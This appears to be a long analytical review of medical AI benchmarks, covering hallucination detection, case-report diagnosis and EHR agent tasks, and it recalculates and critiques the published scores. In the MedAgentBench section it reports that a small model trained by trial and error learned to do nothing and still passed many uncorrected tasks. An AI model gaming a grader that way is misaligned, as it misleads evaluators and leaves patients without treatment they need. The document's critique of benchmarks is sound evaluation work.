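> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a balanced set, a detector that calls every answer hallucinated can beat GPT-4o's F1 on the hard answers. With 100 hallucinated and 100 true answers, it flags all 200, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.667.

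This comparison holds only if about half of the hard items are hallucinated. MedHallu has one true and one false answer for every question, which suggests an even split, and Qwen2.5-3B's scores support this. When given the abstracts, the model had a precision of 0.514 and an F1 of 0.676, which imply a recall of 0.99. It apparently flagged nearly every answer as hallucinated, so its precision should be close to the share of hallucinated answers in the set. Its F1 on the hard items was 0.661, almost exactly what flagging everything would earn on a balanced set, so the hard subset seems to be balanced too.

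However, a lower F1 doesn't make GPT-4o a worse detector than one that flags everything. F1 gives no credit for correctly accepting true answers. Assuming a balanced set, the published precision and F1 scores allow us to work out what each model did with 100 answers of each kind, without the abstracts:

| Detector | Hallucinated answers caught | True answers wrongly flagged | Accuracy | F1 | F1 on hard answers |
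|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 29 | 73% | 0.737 | 0.625 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 | 25 | 65% | 0.619 | 0.483 |
| UltraMedical 8B | 59 | 31 | 64% | 0.619 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78 | 80 | 49% | 0.606 | 0.556 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 10 | 64% | 0.522 | 0.372 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 | 14 | 63% | 0.515 | 0.347 |

If GPT-4o wrongly flagged true answers at the same rate on the hard items, it caught about 59% of the hard hallucinations and its accuracy was about 65%. That accuracy is well above chance but far too low for a doctor to rely on.

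The table also shows that Qwen2.5-3B was guessing. It got a higher F1 than Gemma-2-9B by flagging most answers, true or false, while Gemma flagged few and was right more often. This weakens Pandit and colleagues' inference that size is not necessarily linked to detection ability, which they based on Qwen2.5-3B outscoring larger models such as Gemma.

Another, simpler reason for Gemma's low score on the hard answers is that it was one of the three filter models, and an answer counts as hard only if all three failed to detect it. This can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3.1 8B was not in the filter and did almost as badly.

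### Abstracts, medical training and "not sure"

Pandit and colleagues reran the test with the relevant part of each abstract in the prompt. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.877 overall, and from 0.625 to 0.811 on the hard answers. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 0.619 to 0.852. Only one of the fourteen models, the medical model OpenBioLLM, got worse.

Such large gains suggest that many of the errors came from missing information, because a model without the abstract has to know or guess what one particular study found. Providing the abstract makes the task reading comprehension, which is closer to a practical use such as checking a summary against the patient's record.

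The paper also reports that general models beat medical ones. Without abstracts, the general models' average F1 score was only slightly higher (0.533 to 0.522), and the medical models did better on the hard answers. The general models' individual scores average 0.554, so the published 0.533 seems to be slightly off. With abstracts, the general models led by 0.784 to 0.660. These averages leave out GPT-4o and compare different families of models, so they can't isolate the effect of medical training.

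UltraMedical is a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing those two models is fairer. Without abstracts, both were right about 64% of the time, and UltraMedical had a higher F1 because it flagged more answers. With abstracts, Llama had a slightly higher F1, at 0.797 to 0.773. Newer medical models may do better. Warner and colleagues tested six recent ones and found that they usually outperformed their general-purpose counterparts across the Medmarks suite, though that result covers many tasks besides hallucination.

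In another experiment, models could answer "not sure". GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.737 to 0.795, but it gave a definite answer to only 34% of the items. Qwen2.5-14B's F1 rose from 0.619 to 0.762, and it answered 28%. Declining to judge doubtful claims is sensible, but someone would still have to check the items the models left undecided. OpenBioLLM scored close to random guessing, yet it answered 99.7% of the items, and its F1 hardly improved. When GPT-4o had the abstracts, it answered 95%, and the "not sure" option slightly lowered its F1.

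Some of the errors do reveal medical knowledge. For one question, the team generated many false answers claiming that well-differentiated liver cancers (whose cells still resemble normal ones) are clinically early cancers. Versions that gave slow growth as the reason fooled the models, but those that gave "high histological grade" did not. A high grade means that the cells look very abnormal, which contradicts the question. Across the dataset, false answers that fooled the models were also slightly closer in meaning to the true ones (average similarity 0.715, compared with 0.696 for those that did not).

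### Later scores

All these results date from early 2025, and the prompt required a single-digit answer, which left models little chance to reason in writing. There is little evidence on newer systems. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a safety system for medical chatbots with a component that rates the risk of hallucination from 1 to 5. It reached an F1 of 0.785 on 200 MedHallu samples. It caught invented mechanisms reliably but was weaker on subtle errors that fitted their context.

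Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedHallu* suggests faster progress. It tests 13 models on 2,000 items, two for each of 1,000 questions, as part of MedHELM, a large suite of medical benchmarks. The lab marks the benchmark as saturated. If it is, GPT-4o's score of 0.625 is only of historical interest. But the abstracts affected scores so much in 2025 that a high score means little unless we know whether the models had them.

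### From abstracts to patients

Even a model with a perfect score on MedHallu would demonstrate only a small part of clinical reasoning. Suppose an item asked whether a clear leg ultrasound rules out a lung clot, and proposed "yes" as the answer. A good detector would flag that answer as wrong. But for the doctor treating the woman with the swollen calf, knowing that a clear ultrasound doesn't rule out a lung clot is only one step among many. MedHallu has no patient whose condition changes and no decision to make. Some of its questions aren't about people, such as one about cell death in the leaves of the lace plant.

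*MHB* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for hallucination in conditions closer to clinical work, using 4,695 samples based on medical conversations and published case reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a trap to each sample, choosing from 14 types in five groups: factual errors, inconsistent thinking, faulty diagnostic reasoning, invented procedures or sources, and outdated knowledge. The tested model must respond in its own words, without being warned that something is wrong.

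In one conversation, a user reports severe chest pain and sweating. The assistant's earlier reply, which Gemini has rewritten, blames stress and recommends rest at home. The user then asks how best to rest. A safe model must reject the premise, recognise a possible heart attack and send the user to emergency care. In a case-report example about a man with blood in his urine, the model is asked for his tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist. Both tasks require the model to notice a false assumption while doing something else. MedHallu's direct question never tests this. The chest pain example also requires the model to overturn an earlier judgment.

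Human checking is also more thorough. Sixty licensed physicians in China reviewed the samples and confirmed that each trap was plausible but false, and that the marking criteria matched it. DeepSeek-R1 judged the answers against 20,288 criteria, and the hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model failed. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest overall rate, 29.1%, and Qwen3-235B the highest, 59.0%. The ranking varied by task. Claude failed 16.5% of the criteria in conversations but 34.6% on case reports, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly better at 32.3%.

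These rates do not measure how often models hallucinate in ordinary use, because every sample contains a trap. Some criteria also measure something other than hallucination. In the tumour example, the answer must discuss kidney function as well as reject the fake index. A model that rejected the index but left out the kidneys would receive a hallucination rate of one in three without having made anything up. Gemini wrote the traps and DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers, and both were among the six models tested, which could have affected their scores. The physicians reviewed the traps but did not answer them, so there is no human score for comparison. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores severity, so a harmless slip and a dangerous recommendation each count as one failed criterion.

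Newer models still hallucinate often under difficult conditions. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in multi-turn conversations, including some about medical guidelines. On the guideline questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 85.6% without web search and 29.2% with it. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, search lowered the rate from 74.0% to 48.8%. Access to sources helped a great deal, as the abstracts did in MedHallu, but it did not eliminate errors.

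## What does MedCaseReasoning measure?

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can diagnose a patient from a case report and whether it gives the same reasons as the doctors who wrote the report. A case report is a journal article about one patient, usually someone with a rare or puzzling disease. The model reads the patient's history, examination and early test results, then names a diagnosis without being given answer options. It receives one score for the diagnosis and another for its reasoning trace, the written steps it produces before its answer.

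The second score is new. On MedQA, a model earns full marks for choosing the right letter even if its reasoning is wrong. Wu and colleagues cite *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-4 could reach the correct diagnosis for incorrect reasons in up to a third of cases. Marking reasons usually means paying experts to read every answer. Case reports offer a cheaper standard to mark against, because many authors explain why they preferred one diagnosis and rejected the others.

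### From 98,994 reports to 897 test cases

Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 free-access case reports published between January 2005 and April 2025 in PubMed Central, an online archive of medical papers. They kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", because these were likely to discuss competing diagnoses. They then used OpenAI's o4-mini to rewrite each report in three parts: a case presentation, a numbered list of the authors' reasons with supporting quotations, and the final diagnosis. They instructed the model to include in the case presentation only what the doctors knew before they listed possible diagnoses, and to omit anything that gave away the answer.

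The same model also rated the reports. The team dropped those with major gaps in the presentation, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428. Gemini 2.5 Pro then checked each rewritten case against its source for invented details, leaked answers and whether it could be solved from the information given. The team removed every case it flagged, which left 14,489. For the test, Wu and colleagues chose 897 cases rated at least 4 out of 5 both for how openly the reports' authors explained their reasoning and for how much the diagnosis depended on combining several findings.

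The paper lists 13,092 training cases. Adding the test cases brings the count to 13,989, which is 500 short of the total. Warner and colleagues list 13,592 training cases for the same dataset, 500 more than the paper does, so the missing cases are probably a validation set, which developers use to check a model during training.

Four physicians checked only the finished cases, reviewing 100 chosen at random for 10 to 20 minutes each. Of these, 98% contained no invented details. In 93%, the listed reasons were faithful to the report and clinically relevant. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the report and a reader could reasonably infer it from the presentation. If diagnoses in the test set are faulty at the same rate, about 70 of its 897 cases have an answer that is wrong or can't reasonably be inferred, and a perfect diagnostician would score a little over 90%.

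The paper's full-length example seems to be one of the faulty cases. A 47-year-old woman has suspicious calcium deposits on a mammogram, and a needle biopsy shows ductal carcinoma in situ, an early breast cancer. The presentation ends when she chooses to have the breast removed. The expected diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a very rare tumour. Both reasons listed for it concern how the cells look or stain under a microscope, but the presentation includes none of those findings. A model that relied on the biopsy would get the diagnosis wrong, and it could match the listed reasons only by guessing what the pathologist later saw.

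### How reasoning recall works

The score for reasons is called reasoning recall. For each case *i*, R is the set of reasons in the report and T is the set of reasons in the model's trace. The score is the share of the report's reasons that also appear in the trace, averaged over all N cases:

> Reasoning recall = (1/N) × Σ |Rᵢ ∩ Tᵢ| / |Rᵢ|

The paper illustrates this with a patient who became psychotic after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, an inherited condition in which copper builds up in the body. The authors diagnosed schizophrenia after rejecting three other explanations:

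- Wilson disease had not returned, because a brain scan and blood tests showed no sign of excess copper.
- Tacrolimus, a drug that prevents the body from rejecting the new liver, was not to blame. Its level had not risen before the psychosis began, and the psychosis continued after the level fell.
- The doctors found no drug use or other medical condition that could explain the symptoms.

Llama 3.1 8B's answer included only one of the three reasons, the normal copper results, so its recall was 33%. Its diagnosis was "post-liver-transplant psychosis". A version that Wu and colleagues trained on other case reports produced a diagnosis of schizophrenia, and its answer covered all three alternatives, for a recall of 100%.

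The trained model's trace also contains a reason that appears to be backwards. It rules out liver rejection from missed doses because the patient's level of tacrolimus, an anti-rejection drug, was low. A low level makes missed doses and rejection more likely. This reason did not affect the score, because recall counts only matches with the report's list. Wu and colleagues deliberately left extra reasons out of the scoring, because case reports rarely list every sensible consideration and a reason missing from the report may still be a good one. As a result, a model can add any number of false reasons without losing marks.

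Most of the reasons listed in the paper's examples explain why a diagnosis was rejected, so recall largely measures whether a model considers the same alternatives as the authors and rejects them for similar reasons. This is part of clinical reasoning. For the woman with the swollen calf, the model would need to explain why heart failure and pneumonia fit less well than a lung clot.

The lists of reasons are short, however. A physician checked o4-mini's matching on 33 cases, which had 89 reasons in total, and agreed with 84 of the 89 decisions. The cases averaged fewer than three reasons each, so missing one typically lowers a model's score for that case by a third or more.

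### Scores in May 2025

Wu and colleagues ran every model ten times on each case. They report "10-shot" accuracy, the share of cases a model got right in at least one of its ten attempts. Elsewhere, "10-shot" usually means that the prompt includes ten worked examples.

| Model | Right in one attempt | Right in any of ten | Reasoning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 47.0% | 64.5% | Trace not available |
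| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.0% | 48.0% | 64.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 27.2% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| MedReason-8B, fine-tuned | 30.3% | 50.1% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1% | 33.2% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 27.8% | 47.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 24.9% | 42.5% | 48.6% |

The paper justifies allowing ten attempts by noting that a differential diagnosis usually contains five to ten conditions. But a model may give the same wrong answer in all ten attempts, whereas a doctor's list contains different conditions in order of likelihood. A doctor using the model would also have no answer key to show which attempt was right. The one-attempt score is closer to what that doctor would experience, and with one attempt o3 got fewer than half of the cases right.

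The fine-tuned models were trained on the 13,092 training cases. Each model first joined the numbered reasons for each case into a continuous passage, without adding anything, and then learned to produce such passages. Because each model wrote its own training text, it could not pick up knowledge from a stronger model. The abstract reports average relative gains of 29% in accuracy and 41% in recall, but the results in the table show roughly the reverse, with gains of 41% in ten-attempt accuracy and 29% in recall.

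Over ten attempts, fine-tuned MedReason-8B slightly outscored DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, though the difference is within the margin of error. In a single attempt it scored slightly lower. The gains from fine-tuning were smaller when Wu and colleagues tested the models on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, teaching sessions in which an expert works through a difficult case. MedReason-8B's score over ten attempts rose from 29.5% to 34.8%, compared with 43.7% for DeepSeek-R1, and its one-attempt score rose only from 16.9% to 17.9%. But Llama's one-attempt score more than doubled, from 7.0% to 16.9%, so at least some of what the models learned was useful beyond the benchmark.

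The gains in recall are harder to interpret. The training passages all follow the pattern of a case report, raising an alternative diagnosis and then ruling it out. A model that adopts this pattern will match more of the reasons in other case reports, even if it weighs the evidence no better than before. The pattern can't explain the better diagnoses, because the diagnosis is marked separately.

### Newer models

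The most useful recent scores come from Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*. The table also shows the same models' scores on MedQA.

| Model | MedCaseReasoning | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.0 | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 52.5% | 88.9% |
| MedGuideX-9B | 41.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.7% | 73.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 23.6% | 79.3% |

The percentages are based on one answer for each of the 897 cases, so GPT-5.0's score should be compared with o3's 47.0%, not o3's 64.5%. That comparison is still rough, because GPT-4o mini judged o3's diagnoses in 2025 and GPT-5.4 mini judged GPT-5.0's.

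All these scores may be too low. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured Qwen 3.5 9B at 91.9% on MedQA, almost 19 points higher than here, and GPT-5 has scored over 95% elsewhere. The 48.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 is below what some much weaker models achieve. Perhaps the models weren't allowed to reason for long enough, or a program failed to recognise some of their answers. The same problem could have lowered the scores on the case reports. The table also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so 55% may not be the current limit.

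MedCaseReasoning is still harder than the exams. Warner and colleagues place it among the most difficult of their open-ended benchmarks, and every model in the table except Claude Haiku 4.5 scored at least 30 points lower on it than on MedQA. Some of that gap arises because MedCaseReasoning offers no answer options and includes unsolvable cases.

MedGuideX-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Shen and colleagues trained on clinical guidelines. They converted 2,793 recommendations into small computer programs that take a patient's details and return the recommended action. They used the programs to generate answers to thousands of practice questions, including some that asked how the recommendation would change if one finding were different. This training raised the model's MedCaseReasoning score by 8.7 points without using any of the benchmark's training cases. After training, the model correctly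 diagnosed 133 cases it had previously got wrong, but misdiagnosed 55 it had previously got right.

### Does higher recall mean better reasoning?

Wu and colleagues found that models with higher recall also tended to diagnose more accurately (r = 0.71, where 1 is a perfect correlation). They take this as a sign that recall is a useful proxy for performance. However, the reported p-values correspond to a comparison of only eight models, and part of the correlation could come from how they chose which traces to score. For each case, they scored the trace from one of a model's ten attempts, chosen at random from those with a correct diagnosis if there were any. A stronger model therefore has more of its correct attempts scored, and a correct attempt probably mentions more of the authors' reasons. DeepSeek-R1 was right in 32% of single attempts, but the attempt scored for recall was correct in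 48% of cases. Its recall on an ordinary attempt may therefore be lower than 64.2%.

Shen and colleagues' results weaken the link further. MedGuideX-9B stated 62.8% of the authors' reasons and GPT-5.0 only 50.8%, although GPT-5.0 diagnosed far more cases correctly. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.0 reasons well but writes down less of it. OpenAI does not release its models' full traces, which is why Wu and colleagues gave o3 no recall score at all, so GPT-5.0's figure presumably reflects the explanation it chose to show. (Whether a visible trace reflects how a model reached its answer is a separate problem.)

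Recall also correlated with the length of a model's trace (0.79), more strongly than it did with accuracy. A longer trace has more chances to mention each reason, and recall does not penalize wrong guesses. But careful reasoning also takes more words, so the correlation alone does not prove that padding raises recall. Researchers could test this by asking one model for short and long versions of the same reasoning, much as Zhao and colleagues did with laboratory reports.

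Physicians do seem to value completeness. Shen and colleagues had two physicians compare explanations by MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5.0 for 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly. The physicians did not know which model had written each explanation. In 40 comparisons, they judged MedGuideX's explanation more complete 36 times and GPT-5.0's three times. They judged MedGuideX's reasoning more valid 23 times and GPT-5.0's six times. These margins exaggerate the difference because the case selection favoured MedGuideX's explanations.

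The most important figure that nobody has reported is the share of the authors' reasons that another specialist would write down after reading the same presentation. Two good doctors can reach the same diagnosis by ruling out different alternatives. If specialists typically matched 60% of the listed reasons, DeepSeek-R1's 64.2% would be an excellent result. Without a figure for specialists, the score can't support the paper's conclusion that models are substantially limited in their ability to reason like clinicians.

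### Case reports as a standard

Doctors who write a case report already know the diagnosis when they choose which findings to mention and which alternatives to discuss. They may leave out mistakes, such as a week of treatment for a disease the patient didn't have. If a reviewer asks about an alternative that nobody considered at the time, they may add it. The published reasoning may therefore differ from what the doctors thought while treating the patient. Wu and colleagues accept that recall measures agreement with this published reasoning, not with a single correct line of thought.

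The case presentation was also written with hindsight. It describes a real patient and is about two and a half times as long as a MedQA vignette, but like an exam question, it is complete from the start, and the relevant findings have already been selected.

Journals also publish unusual cases. A lung clot after a knee replacement is too common to write about, so the woman with the swollen calf would appear in MedCaseReasoning only if she turned out to have a surprising illness. A model that tends to reject the obvious diagnosis would do well on such a test, but in a family doctor's clinic it would lead to needless tests and delay the treatment of common diseases.

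The reports are public, so models may also have seen them in training. o4-mini's rewriting changes the wording but keeps the combination of findings that identifies the patient. Wu and colleagues' data include publication dates, and more than 16% of the cases appeared after the start of 2024, so researchers could compare a model's accuracy on reports from before and after its training data ended. The paper doesn't make this comparison, and few of the reports would be recent enough to make it for 2026 models. Memorization could explain some of the correct diagnoses, but it has not made the test easy, since GPT-5.0 still missed 404 of the 897 diagnoses.

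### MedR-Bench

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*, dealt with two of these problems. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, uses 1,453 case reports from the same archive, all published after July 2024. That was later than the training data of o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, though the makers of the other three models they tested had not disclosed a date. MedR-Bench also has three scores for reasoning instead of one:

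- Efficiency is the share of the model's steps that add something new.
- Factuality is the share of those useful steps that are medically correct, according to an automated system that looks them up in online sources.
- Completeness is the share of the report's reasoning steps that the model mentions, so it is much the same as reasoning recall.

Suppose a model writes ten steps and two repeat earlier ones, so its efficiency is 80%. If six of the other eight are correct, its factuality is 75%. If it covers three of the report's four steps, its completeness is also 75%. MedCaseReasoning would measure only completeness. The backwards claim about tacrolimus would lower a model's factuality, and repetition would lower its efficiency, but a model could still raise its completeness by listing many true but marginal points.

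By default, MedR-Bench compares the reasoning that models include in their answers, not their private traces. This allows it to score o3-mini alongside DeepSeek-R1, but it may miss reasons that a model considered and did not repeat in its answer. Qiu and colleagues found that around 90% or more of the steps were factually correct, but that models often left out important ones. MedCaseReasoning's recall score alone could not have shown that omissions were more typical than factual errors.

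DeepSeek-R1 was right in 89.8% of MedR-Bench's 957 diagnosis cases when it received all the test results, compared with 32.0% in one attempt on MedCaseReasoning, although both benchmarks use case reports from the same archive. One likely reason is that MedCaseReasoning withholds later findings that would settle the diagnosis, whereas a complete set of results may include a scan or biopsy that almost identifies the disease. When DeepSeek-R1 had to request the tests itself, its accuracy on MedR-Bench fell to 71.8% with one round of requests and 76.2% with unlimited rounds. The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in marking and from MedCaseReasoning's selection of cases that require combining several findings. We therefore can't learn much about a model from its score on a case-report benchmark unless we also know how much of each case it was given.

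The models were worse at choosing tests than at interpreting them. In one round, DeepSeek-R1 requested 43.6% of the tests that the patients' doctors had ordered, the highest share of the five models. More rounds did not help, because models kept asking for results they already had or that did not exist. As with MR-Bench, the answer key records what the doctors did, so some of the missed tests may have been unnecessary. Qiu and colleagues could not score completeness for this task because case reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered a test. Case reports are therefore a poor source of arguments about what to do next, although they are a good source of arguments about diagnoses.

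### ClinBench, CPC-Bench and Dr. CaBot

Two other benchmarks built from journal cases include a comparison with doctors, which MedCaseReasoning lacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced ClinBench in *Benchmarking LLMs on Authentic Cases from Medical Journals*. It has more than 2,000 questions in 11 specialties and keeps the full patient information and test results from each case. They tested over 20 models and a group of medical experts. The experts still had an advantage within their own specialties, but the models did better across all 11. Both results are plausible, since no doctor specialises in 11 fields. The models' breadth could be useful to a patient with a puzzling illness, who may not know which specialist to see.

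*Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CPC-Bench, a set of ten tasks drawn from 7,102 of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences, dating back to 1923. In these conferences, the expert traditionally reasons through the case before learning the answer, which reduces the problem of hindsight. On 377 recent cases, o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first 60% of the time and in its top ten 84% of the time, better than a group of 20 physicians. In Wu and colleagues' test on similar cases, o3 found the diagnosis in 62.3% of cases over ten separate attempts. The cases and marking differ, but a model probably gets more credit for alternative diagnoses when it gives a ranked list.

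The same team built Dr. CaBot, an AI system that takes the expert's place and presents its reasoning as text or as a narrated slide show. Physicians who read its differential diagnoses alongside those of human experts misidentified the author in 46 of 62 trials, and they rated CaBot's text more highly. Those ratings are evidence that a model can write arguments that doctors find convincing, but these arguments can still contain false steps that a reader may miss without checking each claim against the case.

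## What do MedAgentBench and its successors measure?

An agent is a model that acts through software tools over several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers. In a hospital, most of these tools belong to the electronic health record (EHR), the computer record of a patient's notes, results, orders and medicines. A chatbot can recommend a blood thinner for the woman with the swollen calf, but an agent has to find her kidney results and last spring's ulcer in several hundred pages of her record, then order the drug with the right patient number, drug code, dose, route and start time. A doctor can correct a mistake in a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a mistake in an agent's order can reach the patient.

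MedAgentBench, which a Stanford team published in 2025, tests this kind of work in a simulated medical record system. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025), Jonathan Chen, the benchmark's senior author, distinguished AI agents, which can do things, from chatbots, which say things.

### FHIR

MedAgentBench and most of its successors use FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that the large commercial record systems support for exchanging health records. FHIR divides a record into small units called resources, such as a description of the patient, a single laboratory result or a drug order. Resources refer to one another, so a drug order may give the drug's name only through a link to a separate resource. Standard codes identify tests, drugs and procedures.

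Software reads resources with a GET request and creates new ones with a POST request. An agent in a FHIR simulation therefore makes the same kind of requests as it would in a hospital. FHIR also makes marking easier because an order is a form with named fields, so a program can compare each field with the correct value.

### The 300 tasks

Two physicians wrote MedAgentBench's 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories of 30. Half the tasks only require the model to report information, such as a patient's age or average blood sugar, and the other half require an entry or order. The simulated record system holds 785,207 deidentified records from 100 real patients. The model has nine functions for searching the record and placing orders, and it gets one attempt at each task, with at most eight rounds of requests. A program checks each order against rules, but the system does not execute it, so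 the record stays the same.

One category concerns potassium. The agent must look up a patient's latest potassium level and order a replacement if it is low. The instructions set the threshold at 3.5 milliequivalents (mEq) per litre and prescribe 10 mEq for every 0.1 below it. For a patient whose level is 3.1, the dose is:

> (3.5 − 3.1) / 0.1 × 10 mEq = 40 mEq

The instructions also supply the drug code. The agent has to find the right result, do the arithmetic and fill in the form correctly. The task doesn't require it to judge what level is dangerous, investigate why the potassium is low or decide whether the rule suits this patient. The woman with the swollen calf has poor kidney function, so 40 mEq could raise her potassium too far. A careful doctor might give her less and repeat the test sooner, but the checker would mark that order wrong.

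*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) calls such work protocol execution and distinguishes it from a physician's judgement. The work is still useful, because hospitals have many standing orders of this kind and a wrong dose or a missed result can harm someone. The scoring is also more objective than for most of the benchmarks discussed so far, because it needs no LLM judge and anyone can trace a failure to a particular field. But a program can check the potassium order only because somebody has already turned the decision into a formula. No formula of this kind settles the harder decision of whether to give a blood thinner to a woman with a recent ulcer and a fresh wound.

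### Is MedAgentBench saturated?

In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the highest score, 69.67%. It completed 128 of the 150 information tasks (85.33%) but only 81 of the 150 that required an entry or order (54%). GPT-4o scored 64% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62%, but the newer Gemini 2.0 Pro scored only 18%. The newer Gemini model is unlikely to have so much less medical knowledge, so the required format probably accounts for much of the difference.

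Better software soon raised the scores. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues rewrote the prompts and added tools that format the model's answers and construct its web requests. They also gave the agent a memory of its earlier failures. Warner and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 then scored 91% without the memory and 98% with it. Each category contains 30 versions of one task, so a lesson from one failure can help with many other tasks. The 98% therefore better measures how an agent performs after practice in one system than how it would perform at first in a new one.

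By July 2026, leading models could do nearly as well without such a memory. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Cura 1T* that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.3% and GPT-5.5 89.4%. Their own medical model, Cura 1T, scored 94.0%, one task more than Claude, and a version they trained specifically for this kind of work scored 97.3%. The original MedAgentBench is therefore close to saturated, and small differences between strong models mean little. Kimi-K2.6, the general model they built Cura 1T from, scored 84.7%. It often chose the right clinical action but left out a required field or entered the wrong code.

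Mantravadi and colleagues also found faults in the test. They examined the original tasks together with 300 newer ones from version 2, for a total of 600. An agent that did nothing passed 41.7% of them, because many patients needed no treatment. Some of these passes may reflect lenient marking, since the corrected benchmark contains 463 tasks that require an answer or action, which leaves at most 137 of the 600 (23%) that required neither. When the team trained a small model by trial and error on the uncorrected tasks, it learned within 200 steps to do nothing, and it passed none of the tasks that required action.

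Some checkers also enforced rules that were not in the instructions. For instance, they accepted a drug's route only as plain text, not in FHIR's own coded format. Another checker used the current date to decide whether a patient's follow-up scan was due, so the right answer to four tasks changed over time. The team documented the hidden rules, set a constant date and removed many of the tasks that required no action. An agent that does nothing now passes only 8.9% of the remaining 508 tasks.

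GPT-5.5 had the best score on this corrected version, 78.7%. The results for the ten original categories suggest that there is less room for improvement than this score implies. The table shows the share of tasks passed, counting only tasks that required an answer or action.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a patient's record number | 93% | 7% | 100% |
| Give a patient's age | 100% | 100% | 0% |
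| Record a blood pressure | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Check a magnesium level | 100% | 83% | 60% |
| Order magnesium if it is low | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Average recent blood sugars | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Give the latest blood sugar | 40% | 33% | 0% |
| Refer to an orthopaedic surgeon | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Order potassium if it is low | 97% | 47% | 97% |
| Reorder an outdated diabetes test | 3% | 47% | 0% |

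Weak medical reasoning can't explain this pattern of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed 97% of the potassium orders correctly but failed every question about a patient's age. The testing software rejected 443 of the model's 554 responses because they broke the format rules. GPT-5.5 handled potassium orders almost perfectly but failed every magnesium order, a very similar task. All six models scored zero on one of the newer tasks, averaging a patient's heart rate.

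The interface also affects scores a great deal. Mantravadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through a second interface to the same record system, using the standard format for calling tools, and the model passed only about 16% of the training tasks. Format errors are real failures, since the patient gets nothing from an order that the system rejects. But they are much easier to fix than poor clinical judgement, because a hospital can often correct them with clearer instructions or better software.

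### Finding information in a large record

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) focuses on finding information. It has 2,931 questions, originally from hospital staff, each about one patient in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. A typical question asks when a patient's breathing rate first fell below a given value that day. The average patient has about 9,000 resources, roughly 3 million tokens of text, which was too much for the models to read at once. For about a quarter of the questions, the correct answer is that the record contains no such event.

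The best agent, which used o4-mini, answered 50% of the questions correctly. It could search repeatedly and write short programs to sort through the results. Without the programs, the same model scored 20%. When asked how many times staff had measured a patient's output from an ostomy (a surgical opening in the abdomen), one agent searched the patient's procedures and answered zero. The record listed 68 measurements, but they were stored as observations rather than procedures. Another agent searched for the breathing rate under its international code and found nothing, because the database used a local code.

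Both errors would mislead a doctor, but they show unfamiliarity with one database more than weak reasoning about patients. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, to answer such questions and gave it their own tools, and it reached 77%. A model that small is unlikely to have more medical knowledge than o4-mini, so practice and better tools probably explain its higher score.

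### PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) requires much more clinical judgement. Its 100 tasks come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a family doctor or other generalist sends a question to a specialist, who reads the patient's record and replies with advice. The tasks cover 21 specialties and fall into four types: interpreting results, prescribing, planning treatment, and deciding what further tests a patient needs. An agent makes an average of 27 requests to the record system and may use up to 100 turns.

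Each task has its own copy of the record system, which contains one patient's real but disguised record. The agent has 14 tools for searching the record, placing orders, sending messages and writing notes. The system carries out these requests, which MedAgentBench does not do, so an order changes the record and a program can then check whether the order is there. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks. If one objected to something, a model proposed changes, and physicians had to approve each change before the task entered the benchmark.

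Liu and colleagues divided the tasks into 670 checkpoints and marked them in three ways:

- Programs check the record directly, for instance for a statin order in the right dose range.
- For calculations, a model extracts the agent's result from its note, and a program compares it with the correct value. One example is a score for the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation.
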